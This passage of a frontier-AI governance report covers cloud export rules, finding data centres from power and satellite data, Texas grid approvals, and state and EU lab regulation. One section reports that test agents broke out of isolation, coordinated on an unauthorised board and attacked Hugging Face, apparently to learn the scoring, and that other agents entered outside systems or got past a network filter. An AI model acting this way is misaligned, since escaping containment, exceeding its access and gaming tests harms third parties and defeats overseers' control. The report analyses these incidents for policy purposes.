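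### Whether BIS may regulate a service

BIS regulates goods, software and technology. Its earlier guidance, quoted by WilmerHale, was that "the service of providing computational capacity would not be subject to the EAR", the US export regulations, because the provider sends nothing to the user. BIS also supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill Congress has not passed that would give BIS power to restrict access through the cloud. That support suggests BIS thought it needed the new power, so WilmerHale considers it unclear whether BIS has authority for every part of the November rule.

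BIS can reply that it is regulating chips according to their use, as it has done for years. This is most convincing for new exports, such as an accelerator that Nvidia ships to Malaysia, because BIS clearly has authority over the shipment and can ask what the chip is for. The argument is weaker for a Malaysian operator that imported its chips legally and has since found a Chinese customer. BIS defines that change of use as a "transfer (in-country)", a category that export law already covers, even though the chips stay in the same rack with the same owner. WilmerHale notes that the rule does not identify which prohibition a licence would lift for operators that already had Chinese customers.

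BIS also says that some earlier rentals were already illegal. It reads the phrase "for an entity" in the October 2023 rule as covering exports to a data centre if a Chinese company used more than half of the centre's compute. It tells companies that broke the rule to report themselves. Morrison Foerster calls BIS's statements about past arrangements "contestable", and providers can point to BIS's guidance that compute services were not covered. BIS answers that the violation was exporting the chips on a Chinese company's behalf, which the guidance on services did not excuse.

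The two tests can give different results. If a Chinese company rents 600 of a data centre's 1,000 H100s, it uses more than half of the compute but stays below the new threshold of 12 million TPP. If it rents 40,000 of 100,000, it uses less than half of the compute but more than fifty times the threshold. Rentals like the second would have been lawful before November 2026 even on BIS's reading, unless the company was also behind the purchase of the chips. The dispute over past deals therefore matters most for data centres built mainly to serve one Chinese customer.

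### How well a cut-off works

A cloud provider can cut off a customer's access to computing much faster than a government can through export controls. In September 2025 Microsoft disabled some cloud and AI services for a unit of Israel's defence ministry, after The Guardian reported that Israeli military intelligence was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on its servers. Microsoft said it had investigated using its own business records and had not opened the customer's data. It could have restored the services just as quickly, whereas a chip exporter cannot take back an accelerator and return it a month later. A government could use providers' power to suspend services to make a lab comply with a safety rule, restoring access once the lab had done so.

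But many frontier labs don't depend on an outside provider. Epoch AI estimates that Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI, which mostly use chips their companies own, accounted for just over half of the compute used by the five leading American labs at the end of 2025. OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their compute, but some of their providers are also investors. Heim and colleagues warn that such providers have a strong incentive to help conceal a violation, because both companies profit from the lab's progress. They suggest extra outside scrutiny and protection for whistleblowers. Antitrust law could also limit the closest partnerships.

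Shell companies are another difficulty, because a Chinese buyer can set up a company elsewhere with local directors and rent through it. Many of the identity details providers collect are also easy to fake. The November rule covers who controls a customer as well as who owns it, but a supplier in California may still have to rely on answers that a data centre in Jakarta obtained from a reseller. Checks would probably work best for the largest rentals, where a new company with no known business would have to explain why it needed 20,000 accelerators.

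Customers may also distrust a provider that reports to a foreign government. In 2022 the US government ordered Microsoft, under a surveillance law, to give it access to at least 42,000 accounts. Chinese law requires citizens and companies to help with state intelligence work if told to. Heim and colleagues think privacy is a smaller problem for frontier AI than for cloud services in general, because the customers are a few companies and data-protection laws mainly protect individuals. They suggest that a provider could report on customers from an allied country to that country's government, which might then share some of the information with Washington.

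### Where the data centres are

American hyperscalers have data centres in many countries, whose laws can conflict with US law. Since 2018, the US CLOUD Act has helped American authorities obtain data that US providers store abroad. However, the European Court of Justice has struck down two agreements on sending personal data to the United States because they did not protect Europeans' privacy well enough.

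Host countries can also collect information themselves. In November 2026 Malaysia's trade minister said that data centres there would have to disclose their AI chip imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). A country without AI data centres has no such records to collect. Its companies and public services rent compute from abroad, so a foreign government could cut them off, while their own government could do little to monitor or restrain the provider. Heim and colleagues noted in 2024 that India, Japan and the United Kingdom were exploring ways to build more compute at home, and thought that greater self-reliance could make countries less interested in common rules.

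If one country's rules are strict, customers may go elsewhere. BIS has leverage over a foreign operator that wants American chips, but little over a Chinese cloud company that runs Huawei's accelerators in China. Alibaba and Tencent are also hyperscalers, and they are under the Chinese government's authority. For now, Huawei makes too few chips to replace all the compute that Chinese companies rent abroad, so many of them probably still need foreign data centres. If Huawei's output grows enough, they could move that work to China.

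## Electricity demand as a sign of large AI projects

A government can demand records from a data-centre operator only if it knows the data centre exists and has authority over the operator. To find an undeclared site, or one in a rival country, it may have to start by looking for the building itself. Almost all the electricity that chips use turns into heat, so a site with tens of thousands of accelerators needs bulky equipment, most of it outdoors, to bring power in and carry heat away.

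### What a large site looks like from outside

Epoch AI's *Methodology* lists three features that together distinguish an AI data centre from a warehouse or factory. Cooling units, usually boxes with fans on top, surround the building or cover its roof. Diesel generators stand in rows beside it in case the main supply fails. A substation is normally nearby, even if the site generates its own power at first, because most sites eventually connect to the grid.

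Construction is visible even earlier. Free Sentinel-2 satellite images show cleared land and new buildings, and commercial images with a resolution of 30 centimetres or better let analysts count the fans on each cooling unit. After reading that Amazon had data centres in Madison County, Mississippi, Epoch AI searched images of the county, found a large cleared area and recognised the buildings because they looked like those at an Amazon site in Indiana.

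Developers of American data centres also normally need an air-quality permit for their diesel generators, and the permit lists the number of generators and the capacity of each. Many local governments publish these documents online, and some applications include blueprints, the number of planned buildings and the owner's name. Other countries publish much less.

### From cooling fans to megawatts

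Epoch AI usually estimates a site's capacity from its cooling equipment:

IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

total facility power = IT power × peak PUE

IT power is the electricity the computing hardware can draw. The cooling overhead allows for heat from sources other than that hardware, such as lights and power supplies. Peak PUE (power usage effectiveness) is the ratio of the whole facility's power capacity to its IT power. Epoch AI assumes a peak PUE of 1.2 for hyperscalers and 1.4 for other owners unless it has better evidence.

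For example, one of Google's buildings in Omaha has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across. The model estimates their total cooling capacity at 210.5 megawatts, and the water flow stated in a permit implies almost exactly the same figure. When Epoch AI knows how many chips a site has, it uses a more reliable method and multiplies that number by the power each chip needs.

The cooling model's results are between 77% and 118% of the other figures Epoch AI has for comparison. Epoch AI calculates that 80% of its IT power estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, so a site listed at 100 megawatts probably has between 71 and 140. Misidentifying the equipment can cause a much larger error. Analysts mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers at a Microsoft building in Wisconsin, and the model gave 1.5 gigawatts, which was unrealistic for the building's size.

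Colossus 2, SpaceXAI's data centre in Memphis, had the most power of any site Epoch AI tracked in September 2026. By November it had fallen to second, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026). The table shows the four largest American sites and two smaller ones, with the last column calculated from Epoch AI's estimates:

| Site | Owner of the chips | IT power (MW) | H100-equivalents | Kilowatts per H100-equivalent |
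|---|---|---|---|---|
| New Carlisle, Indiana | Amazon | 1,037 | 818,000 | 1.27 |
| Colossus 2, Tennessee | SpaceXAI | 946 | 1,112,000 | 0.85 |
| Stargate Abilene, Texas | Oracle | 824 | 1,019,000 | 0.81 |
| Fairwater Atlanta, Georgia | Microsoft | 636 | 769,000 | 0.83 |
| Omaha, Nebraska | Google | 237 | 199,000 | 1.19 |
| Horinger, Inner Mongolia | Huawei | 170 | 81,000 | 2.10 |

The gap between the first two sites is smaller than the usual error, so their order could be wrong. New Carlisle also has about a quarter less computing power than Colossus 2. The figures are capacities rather than measured use, and Epoch AI puts average consumption at 60% to 80% of capacity.

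Epoch AI estimates that the database covered 45% of the world's AI compute in November 2026, with a range of 30% to 78%. It focuses on large sites that opened in 2024 or later and may miss many sites below 100 megawatts.

### Converting a training run into megawatts

The 32,500 H100s that could complete a 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP run in 90 days draw about 41 megawatts before cooling, or 1.275 kilowatts each. Multiplying by 1.2 for cooling and other facility needs gives about 1.53 kilowatts per chip:

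32,500 × 1.53 kilowatts ≈ 50 megawatts

This figure is slightly low because it leaves out some networking equipment. Epoch AI uses a multiplier of 2.5 to cover all such overheads. Multiplying the H100's 700-watt rating by 2.5 gives 1.75 kilowatts per chip and 57 megawatts for the run.

The same run would take less power on Nvidia's newer B200. Each B200 computes about 2.3 times as fast as an H100, so the developer would need 14,300 chips. An eight-chip B200 server draws up to about 14.3 kilowatts, or 2.1 kilowatts per chip with cooling, for a total of 31 megawatts. The developer could also train with 8-bit numbers instead of 16-bit ones, as Epoch AI believes most frontier labs do. That doubles the chip's rated speed, and would halve the power needed if utilisation stayed the same.

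| Use | Chips | Power with cooling |
|---|---|---|
| 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP in 90 days | 32,500 H100s | 50 MW |
| 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP in 90 days | 3,250 H100s | 5 MW |
| Threshold of the 2026 remote-access rule | 758 H100s | About 1 MW |
| 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP in 90 days, 16-bit | 14,300 B200s | 31 MW |
| 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP in 90 days, 8-bit | 7,150 B200s | 15 MW |

Spreading the same training run over twice the time halves the power it needs. A search for large electricity users could find a 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP run on H100s, but it would be very unlikely to find a cluster at the remote-access threshold, because such a cluster needs no more power than many ordinary commercial buildings.

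As computing gets more efficient, electricity demand will keep becoming a weaker sign of large AI projects. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the record for computing capacity at one site has doubled every seven months and the record for power every ten. These rates imply that computing per watt at the newest sites rises by about 40% a year, so the power needed for a run of fixed size falls by about 30% a year. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* (2026) projects that by 2028 that site will have 4.5 times as much compute as now but only 1.7 times as much power.

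Chinese developers that rely on domestic chips are easier to spot because those chips need more power for the same computing capacity. At the efficiency Epoch AI estimates for Horinger, 32,500 H100-equivalents would need 68 megawatts before cooling, compared with 28 megawatts at Colossus 2's efficiency. Export controls therefore make a Chinese training site more visible if they force its owner to use Huawei's chips, but not if the owner obtains smuggled Nvidia chips.

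### What a developer tells the grid operator

In Texas, for example, officials can learn about a data centre before it opens. The Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), supervised by the Public Utility Commission, runs the grid in most of the state. Developers deal with ERCOT through the local utility that will connect them. For a project of 75 megawatts or more, they submit a technical model of the load and signed statements that the project meets the entry requirements. ERCOT then studies whether the grid can supply it.

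In 2026 ERCOT began to study these large projects in groups, starting with Batch Zero. Most applicants had to provide financial security of $50,000 per megawatt by 24 July, according to Mondaq's *Recent Developments In Texas Data Center Interconnections* (2026). ERCOT is due to give them the results by 9 April 2027. ERCOT can exclude a project that gave materially false information, according to Gibson Dunn's *What Governor Abbott's Data Center Audit Directive Means for ERCOT* (2026).

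The utility and ERCOT therefore know about a large project well before it uses any power, but most of the projects they know about may never be built. *Texas Governor Halts Data Center Grid Connections Pending Audit* (Casper, 2026) reported that by August 2026 ERCOT had more than 1,800 connection requests totalling 474 gigawatts, over five times Texas's record demand of 91 gigawatts, set in July. About 90% of the requested power was for data centres. *Data Centers Can Lower Your Electric Bill*, by the advocacy group Life:Powered, cites an estimate that Texas had only 3.4 gigawatts of data centres in operation and 4.7 under construction. Developers had requested more than fifty times that combined amount.

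Requesting power for a speculative project costs little compared with building one. Epoch AI puts the cost of a data centre at about $30 million per megawatt of total power, so the security for Batch Zero is less than 0.2% of the cost of building the project. A developer can also request power at several sites and build at only one. The commission's chairman, Thomas Gleeson, has said that "a lot of that load will not actually come here" (Kern, 2026, *Texas' First Data-Center Permit After The Freeze Went To SpaceX's $24B Starbase*). A 2025 state law, Senate Bill 6, requires applicants to prove that they control a site and to disclose duplicate requests elsewhere in Texas. Even with these rules, a request for power gives an AI regulator only a lead, which it would need to confirm by checking for construction or chip deliveries.

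Federal officials see less of this process because the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission has little jurisdiction over the Texas grid. In October 2025 Energy Secretary Chris Wright asked the commission to write common rules for connecting loads above 20 megawatts to interstate transmission lines. A filing requirement at that threshold would cover a site built for a 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP run on H100s, but not one built for the same run on B200s with 8-bit numbers.

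Malaysia plans to make data centres disclose both their chip imports and their power use, which together could reveal more than either figure alone. DayOne Nusajaya, a data centre in Johor, has about 473 megawatts of IT power, according to Epoch AI. That could support roughly 560,000 H100-equivalents if its chips are as efficient as those at Colossus 2, but only about 325,000 if they are H100s. Import records would narrow that range. If a site then used far more power than its declared chips needed, officials could ask whether it held undeclared equipment.

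### The Texas audit and pause

On 3 August 2026, Governor Greg Abbott (2026) ordered an audit of every data centre seeking a connection to the ERCOT grid and forbade further approvals until the audit was complete. In his letter, he asked about each project's power and water use, on-site generation, public subsidies and owners, but not about its chips, its tenants or what its computers would do. ERCOT sent developers more than 250 questions, and 95% of the projects had responded by early December, according to KEDT's *ERCOT asks data centers to publicly disclose energy, water usage* (2026).

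The public will see much less than the regulators. ERCOT plans to publish combined results and will release an individual project's answers only if the developer consents. By 3 December, only six of more than 400 projects had indicated they would. ERCOT thought that asking to publish exact coordinates had put developers off, so it will ask to publish the county instead. It won't name the projects that refuse.

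The pause had large exemptions. It did not apply to data centres under construction that already had approval to connect, sites that generated all their own power, or places outside the ERCOT grid, according to Houston Public Media's *ERCOT says it plans to complete governor's data center audit by December* (2026). National Law Review's *Governor Abbott Pauses Texas Data Center Interconnections* (2026) reports that about 50 Texas counties are outside that grid.

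In September Abbott also told the state's environmental agency to stop approving permits for data centres. Two advocacy groups found that some construction permits were still getting through, and the agency then shut down its automated filing system, according to Scripps News' *Texas regulators are resuming environmental permits for data centers*. The agency resumed normal reviews on 16 November, before ERCOT had finished its report. The first permit after that appears to have gone to a $24 billion SpaceX project.

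ERCOT planned to finish the audit by 10 December and discuss it with the commission a week later. Abbott lost the November election to Gina Hinojosa, who has promised a new moratorium when she takes office in January.

### What power data cannot show

Facilities other than data centres can also use large amounts of electricity. An aluminium smelter can use several hundred megawatts day and night, and a cryptocurrency mine can look much like an AI site from above and have similar meter readings. Texas regulators class both cryptocurrency mines and data centres as "large computational loads". Satellite images can rule out a smelter, but the difference between accelerators and ordinary servers may be visible only from inside the building.

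A power reading also does not identify the user. Epoch AI lists Google DeepMind as the user of the Omaha site but marks this as speculative. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026) names Anthropic, Cursor and SpaceXAI as users of the chips at that site. Power readings for the whole site could not show which of them was training a model, or whether any of them was. They could show when the site was nearly idle, which would help rule out a large training run during those months.

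A data center that generates all its own power needs no grid connection, so it is harder to find in a grid operator's interconnection queue. Uptime Institute's *Giant data centers* (2026) found that the largest projects proposed in the first half of 2026 still planned to generate all their power off the grid. Gas turbines require a fuel supply and, in the United States, an air-quality permit. They also give off heat, which may make off-grid sites easier to find from above.

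### Whether a state could hide a data centre

Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) follows the construction of Huawei's Horinger data centre in China from land clearing in October 2023. Analysts judged that buildings were operating when images showed colour distortions caused by spinning fans. They also noted cars parked outside one building and water vapour above the towers of another. Huawei was not trying to hide the site. Construction began after an official ceremony, and a local government announced that one building had passed a completion filing. The site therefore shows how much outsiders can learn about an ordinary Chinese data centre, but it is weak evidence of what they could learn about a secret one.

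A state could try to hide a large AI project by withholding permits and grid records and banning press reports. It could put the chips beside a smelter, where an extra 50 megawatts might look like a modest expansion, or release the waste heat into a river. Some of Amazon's standard buildings already hold tens of thousands of accelerators with no obvious cooling fans outside. Epoch AI expects that design to become less practical as chips use more power in less space.

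Scher and Thiergart estimate that a search might find secret sites with more than 50,000 chips. A site with 50,000 H100s would draw about 76 megawatts and could finish a 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP run in 58 days. A state could therefore complete such a run within three months at a somewhat smaller site, which the search might miss.

Splitting a training run across several sites would make each site smaller still. Newer training methods reduce the communication needed between sites by letting each site train its own copy of the model for many steps before combining the results. In 2023, researchers at Google DeepMind reported that one such method, DiLoCo, matched ordinary training on small language models while communicating 500 times less.

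If ten sites with 3,250 H100s apiece shared a 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP training run, each site would draw about 5 megawatts. A 10-gigabit-per-second link can carry the 140 gigabytes of updates for a model with 70 billion parameters in about two minutes. If the sites exchanged updates once an hour, they would lose about 3% of their time to each transfer in one direction, plus some efficiency because their copies of the model would drift apart between exchanges. A state could probably accept both losses.

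Developers' incentive to split a training run across data centres depends on the rules. Scher and Thiergart expect developers to use a few large data centres if nobody restricts frontier training, but expect anyone violating a ban to train covertly, perhaps across many sites. They therefore think inspectors may have to monitor fairly small data centres, such as a 5,000-chip cluster that could join a larger run. Today's satellite evidence is almost entirely about companies with little reason to hide, so the same methods would probably work less well for enforcing a treaty.

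### Grid approval as a lever

A grid operator can refuse to connect a data centre, and the developer cannot always get the same amount of power elsewhere in time. Epoch AI finds that the largest sites go from empty land to operation in under two years, so a delay of several months is substantial. Texas also has some control after a site connects, because Senate Bill 6 requires large users to accept disconnection during a grid emergency.

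These powers would work best in support of another rule. ERCOT could, for example, ask each applicant how many accelerators it planned to install and who its largest tenants were, then pass the answers to an AI regulator. ERCOT already has the forms and a penalty for false answers. But a site built only for a 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP run, whether on H100s or B200s, would fall below its 75-megawatt threshold for large loads. A site built for the 8-bit version of that run would fall below even the audit's lower limit of 25 megawatts.

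Grid approval is a much worse way to decide who may build AI. The Texas pause applied equally to careful labs, reckless labs and cryptocurrency mines, and it didn't affect sites that already had approval. A developer that didn't want to wait could buy turbines or build in another state. SpaceXAI's predecessor, xAI, put gas turbines for Colossus 2 just across the state border from the site, in Mississippi, possibly to get approval faster. New York imposed a year-long halt in July, according to IBTimes UK's *Texas 'AI Epicentre' Pauses Data Center Connections*, but a local halt mostly changes where companies build unless many places act together.

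State and local officials also hold most of the authority, and they answer to voters worried about electricity bills, water and noise. They may block a data centre for reasons unrelated to AI risk, or approve a dangerous project because it brings jobs and tax revenue. The US government has no control over grid connections in China, where the government can give a favoured lab priority for power.

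## Frontier labs as the direct object of regulation

Only the developer can find out what an unreleased model is capable of, change how it behaves and decide who may use it, so a government that wants these things done has to require them of the lab. A grid operator can delay a data centre and a cloud provider can close an account, but neither can make a model safer.

### What only a developer can do

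Labs test whether a model could, for example, help someone make a biological weapon or on its own break into a computer network. Good tests use a version of the model that has not been trained to refuse dangerous requests, because refusals hide the model's abilities and users sometimes find ways around them. For a closed model, only the developer has that version. The lab compares the results with thresholds it set in advance. If the model crosses one, the lab can add safeguards before release, such as filters that block dangerous answers or identity checks for customers who want the riskiest functions.

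The lab also has to stop others from copying the model's weights. A trillion parameters at 16 bits each take up 2 terabytes, which a thief with a 10-gigabit-per-second connection could copy in 27 minutes. If the lab limited outgoing data from the servers holding the weights to 10 gigabytes a day, the theft would take 200 days, giving security staff much longer to notice it.

Labs often use new models internally before releasing them, for instance to write code. They can limit this use by keeping a model off the internet or requiring a person to approve risky actions. If something still goes wrong, the lab has the logs of what the model did.

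### The rules compared

As of early December 2026, the binding rules in force are the EU AI Act and California's SB 53. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois' SB 315 take effect on 1 January 2027, though the main duties in SB 315 do not begin until 2028.

| Instrument | Trigger | Main duties | Outside check | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Models on the EU market; strictest duties presumed to apply above 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP | Test models, reduce risks, secure models, report serious incidents | Commission can demand documents and test models | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
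| California SB 53 | 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP; further duties above $500 million in revenue | Publish a safety framework, report incidents within 15 days, protect whistleblowers | State emergency office receives incident reports | $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act | As in California | Publish a framework, report incidents within 72 hours, summarise risks from internal use | New state office reviews reports | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
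| Illinois SB 315 | As in California | Publish a framework, report incidents within 72 hours, pay for a yearly audit | Independent auditor, from 2028 | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| White House accord | Signature, by six companies | Set up internal controls, a team to check them and a board committee | External auditor | None |

The AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP poses "systemic risk". Its developer must notify the European Commission but can try to rebut the presumption. The Commission can also designate smaller models as posing systemic risk. These duties still apply if a model is published under an open licence, as the news site Arab48 (2026) notes.

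The Commission has been able to enforce the rules since 2 August 2026. According to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, the Commission's AI Office can require documents from a developer, fine it for false or incomplete answers and then evaluate the model. The Act also lets the Commission tell a developer to restrict or withdraw a model. The AI Office sent its first requests in late August, some about security and outside testing and others to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data.

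The American states set their compute threshold ten times higher. They also reserve most duties for "large frontier developers", whose revenue, including affiliates', exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year. Mondaq compares California's law with an earlier version of New York's, which had different triggers. The amended text, *An Act to amend the general business law* (New York State Senate, 2026), closely follows California's. It counts the compute used for later fine-tuning as well as the original training run, and covers developers as soon as they start a run intended to exceed the threshold.

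Only Illinois requires audits. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) reports that from 2028, an auditor with expertise in frontier safety must check every year whether a large developer has substantially complied with the law. The developer must publish a redacted version of the auditor's report within 30 days of receiving it.

In September 2026 California passed two laws, SB 813 and AB 1405, that regulate AI auditors but don't require labs to hire them. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* explains that auditors will have to register with the state and avoid conflicts of interest, and that an audit may reduce a company's liability for harm. Auditors must register starting in 2029, but Governor Gavin Newsom has since ordered officials to bring some deadlines forward by about a year. The Business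 Software Alliance, a trade association, opposed both laws because it feared fragmented standards, while OpenAI supported them, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026).

At the federal level, President Trump and the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* reports that the accord creates no new regulatory requirements. The accord also names no common auditor or test method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, so two companies could pass very different audits.

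On 3 December, the companies that signed the accord agreed to hire their auditors by the end of the month and to have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. They also aim to have their board committees meet by that date. Outsiders will soon be able to check whether each company has an auditor, but they may not be able to see what the auditor finds.

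### How much the laws demand

ARI, an advocacy group that wants federal legislation, argues in *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* that no law requires a developer's safety practices to be adequate for the risks. This is a fair criticism of the state laws. New York can penalise a large developer for breaking its own safety framework, but the developer decides what the framework promises, so it can reduce its risk of penalties by promising less.

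Publication requirements make it somewhat harder for a lab to weaken its own framework. If a lab does so materially, New York and Illinois require it to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days, so customers and journalists can object. But ARI says each of the three leading developers has walked back or worked around its own commitments in the past two years. Publicity evidently did not prevent those changes, although most came before any law required the companies to explain them.

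The state penalties are also small. At the prices Sastry and colleagues assumed, renting enough compute for a 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP run would cost about $520 million, so a $1 million penalty would add 0.2% to the cost. A lab with $20 billion in yearly revenue could face a fine of up to $600 million in the EU, 200 times New York's maximum for a repeat violation. A state penalty may still hurt a lab's reputation or help people suing it over an accident.

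New York's civil penalties for failing to file reports, making false statements or violating a framework apply only to large developers. Smaller labs that train frontier models must also report incidents, but the law sets no such penalty for failing to do so.

The federal government may have more influence than the accord suggests. In June 2026 Trump ordered a voluntary scheme for officials to examine frontier models before release, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* claims that the administration is "regularly preventing frontier model releases based on unspecified criteria". If so, officials already have strong power over American labs, but neither the labs nor the public can tell what a model must do to pass.

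### Regulating the firm or the model

*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) argues that frontier AI laws should cover large developers rather than particular models or their uses. Ball wrote the paper before joining the White House science office.

One reason to regulate the company is that many safety measures apply across its models. Weak passwords or poor monitoring endanger everything a lab has trained. A threshold for individual models also misses combinations of models. A lab could train ten specialised models from scratch with 9 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP each, and none would count as a frontier model under American state law, although the lab would have used nine times the threshold in total.

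The main advantage of a compute threshold is that regulators can apply it before a model exists. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) adds that regulators can roughly predict what a training run will produce from the resources that go into it. The paper ties this benefit to a period when larger runs were the main source of progress, and that is becoming less true.

Revenue is a poor way to decide which companies a company-based rule should cover. Thousands of companies that train no AI models have revenues over $500 million, while a new lab could spend billions of investors' money before it has a product to sell. Spending on AI research would be a better measure, though a lab's accountants would have some freedom over what to count as research.

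The three state laws reserve their strictest duties for companies that exceed both thresholds. This avoids burdening universities and ordinary businesses, but it also lets a lab escape those duties by staying below either threshold. A rule that applied above either 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP or a set level of AI research spending would be harder to avoid. Once a company was covered, its duties could extend to all its risky models, including smaller ones.

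Others would regulate how AI is used rather than the labs that develop it. When Newsom vetoed a broader California bill in 2024, he objected that it based strict standards on model size without adequately considering whether anyone was using the system in a high-risk setting. Regulators can oversee a hospital or bank this way, but the incidents of 2026 happened while labs were testing models, before there was any customer to regulate.

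### What outsiders could confirm in 2026

During a test of their hacking skills in July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, investigated and reported that about 700 of roughly 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had joined the attack. They had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a board that OpenAI had not authorised. METR thought the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test's scoring worked. Regulators could not have learned any of this from records of chips or electricity.

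Infosecurity Magazine also counts four cases in which Anthropic's Claude models got into outside systems without permission after reaching the internet from a test. Meta has disclosed an incident of its own. Some of these cases took months to become known:

| Incident | Date | When outsiders learned of it |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents attack Hugging Face | 11–13 July | Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July; METR reported on 26 August |
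| Claude models enter three organisations' systems | April onwards | Anthropic disclosed the cases on 30 July |
| Intrusion in Australia | June | Australia learned of it in September |

Hugging Face announced the attack four days before OpenAI concluded that its own agents had probably carried it out. A reporting deadline does little to shorten such delays. New York's 72-hour reporting period begins when the developer determines that an incident has occurred or has good reason to believe one has, and OpenAI apparently reached that point a week after the attack ended.

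The New York law might not have required a report at all. Its definition of a "critical safety incident" covers four situations:

- Someone gains access to a model's weights, alters them or steals them, and this causes death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk, meaning more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or over $1 billion in property damage, results in actual harm.
- The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
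- A model deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

The Hugging Face attack could fit only the last description, and even that is legally debatable. Even the theft of a frontier model's weights would not qualify if nobody was hurt.

On 6 November the EU's AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic more questions about how many incidents had occurred and which had affected Europe. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said both companies had filed incident reports, but EU officials still lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). She added that companies sometimes did not know what their own agents were doing.

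It is also unclear whether the AI Act covers models that are not yet on the market. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* reports that some lawyers think it does not. A Commission official said the rules would not apply during testing but would apply if a model escaped and affected the EU market, as happened at Hugging Face. On that reading, the Commission could punish an escape but might be unable to require precautions against one beforehand.

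The incidents led both labs to pause some work. On 18 August OpenAI announced that it had imposed a two-week pause on reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for models meant for release. It also held back its largest planned run until 28 August. On 31 August Anthropic said it had paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. In late September OpenAI announced a wider pause after an agent in training got past a network filter and contacted an outside chatbot.

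These decisions show that a lab can stop training much faster than an export control could make it stop. But the labs chose what to pause and when to resume, and none of the laws required them to prove they had stopped. Satellite images and meter readings could not have confirmed a partial pause. The labs' cloud providers had usage records that might have helped, but the public had to rely mainly on the companies' statements.

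### Auditors and embedded evaluators

METR could reconstruct the Hugging Face attack because it had information from inside OpenAI. But it was investigating a known incident, and it published its report six weeks after the attack. Yearly audits would be slower still, since a lab that began breaking a rule the day after one audit might not be checked again for a year.

An embedded evaluator would work inside the lab all year, with access to unreleased models and records of what they do. In September 2026 Anthropic committed to having such evaluators, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to do the same. Newsom's order that month raised the possibility of state-approved auditors at frontier companies and a government-verified "kill switch".

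An evaluator with enough access could confirm a pause within days and check that the model a lab tested is the one it released. But if the lab pays the evaluators, chooses which systems they see and can end the arrangement, they may hesitate to report problems. A law could give evaluators a right of access and let them report directly to a regulator. California's new rules address part of this problem by barring people from auditing work they were materially responsible for at the company in the previous 12 months.

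Employees are another source of information. Illinois requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal reporting channel, with monthly updates to the employee who made the report and quarterly summaries for directors, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). New York's law has no whistleblower provisions. Employee reports may be the best way to discover a model that a lab has hidden from its auditors, since auditors can't ask to test a model they don't know about.

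### Relocation, internal models and new entrants

Moving its headquarters would do little to free a lab from regulation. New York's law covers frontier models that anyone develops, deploys or operates wholly or partly in the state, so it applies to a Texas lab with customers in Manhattan. California's law does not expressly limit itself to developers based there, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. A lab would have to give up two very large markets to escape both New York's law and the EU's AI Act.

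A lab can more easily evade regulation of a model it hasn't released. If it trains and uses the model only in Tennessee, New York's law may not cover that model, even if the lab sells other models in New York. Developers have to produce transparency reports only when they make a model available to others. For internal models, large developers have to send summaries of their risk assessments to the state, normally within 30 days of the end of each quarter, according to National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*. An assessment from 1 July could therefore reach officials as late as 30 October. The summaries are confidential, so outside researchers could not use them to check a lab's public claims.

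New companies may also grow too fast for the rules to cover them promptly. A lab that earned $400 million in 2027 and $4 billion in 2028 would not count as large until January 2029. Another bill before the Illinois General Assembly acknowledges that smaller developers' models may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future and that lawmakers may then need to act again.

A jurisdiction has little power over developers that do no business there, and even less once people can download their models. Chinese organisations released almost half the frontier models in Akimitsu's 2025 sample. The EU has some influence over them, since its August requests included Chinese companies and it can threaten their access to the European market.

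American state laws also face opposition from Washington. In December 2025 Trump issued an executive order to challenge state AI laws he considered burdensome, and New York's governor signed the RAISE Act eight days later, as Alston & Bird notes. New York has since opened a registration portal and a centre at Binghamton University that will evaluate models and help review safety frameworks, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*. A court ruling or a federal law could still undo much of this within a few years, which is less time than a rival to ASML would need to emerge.

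### The end of the export control on weights

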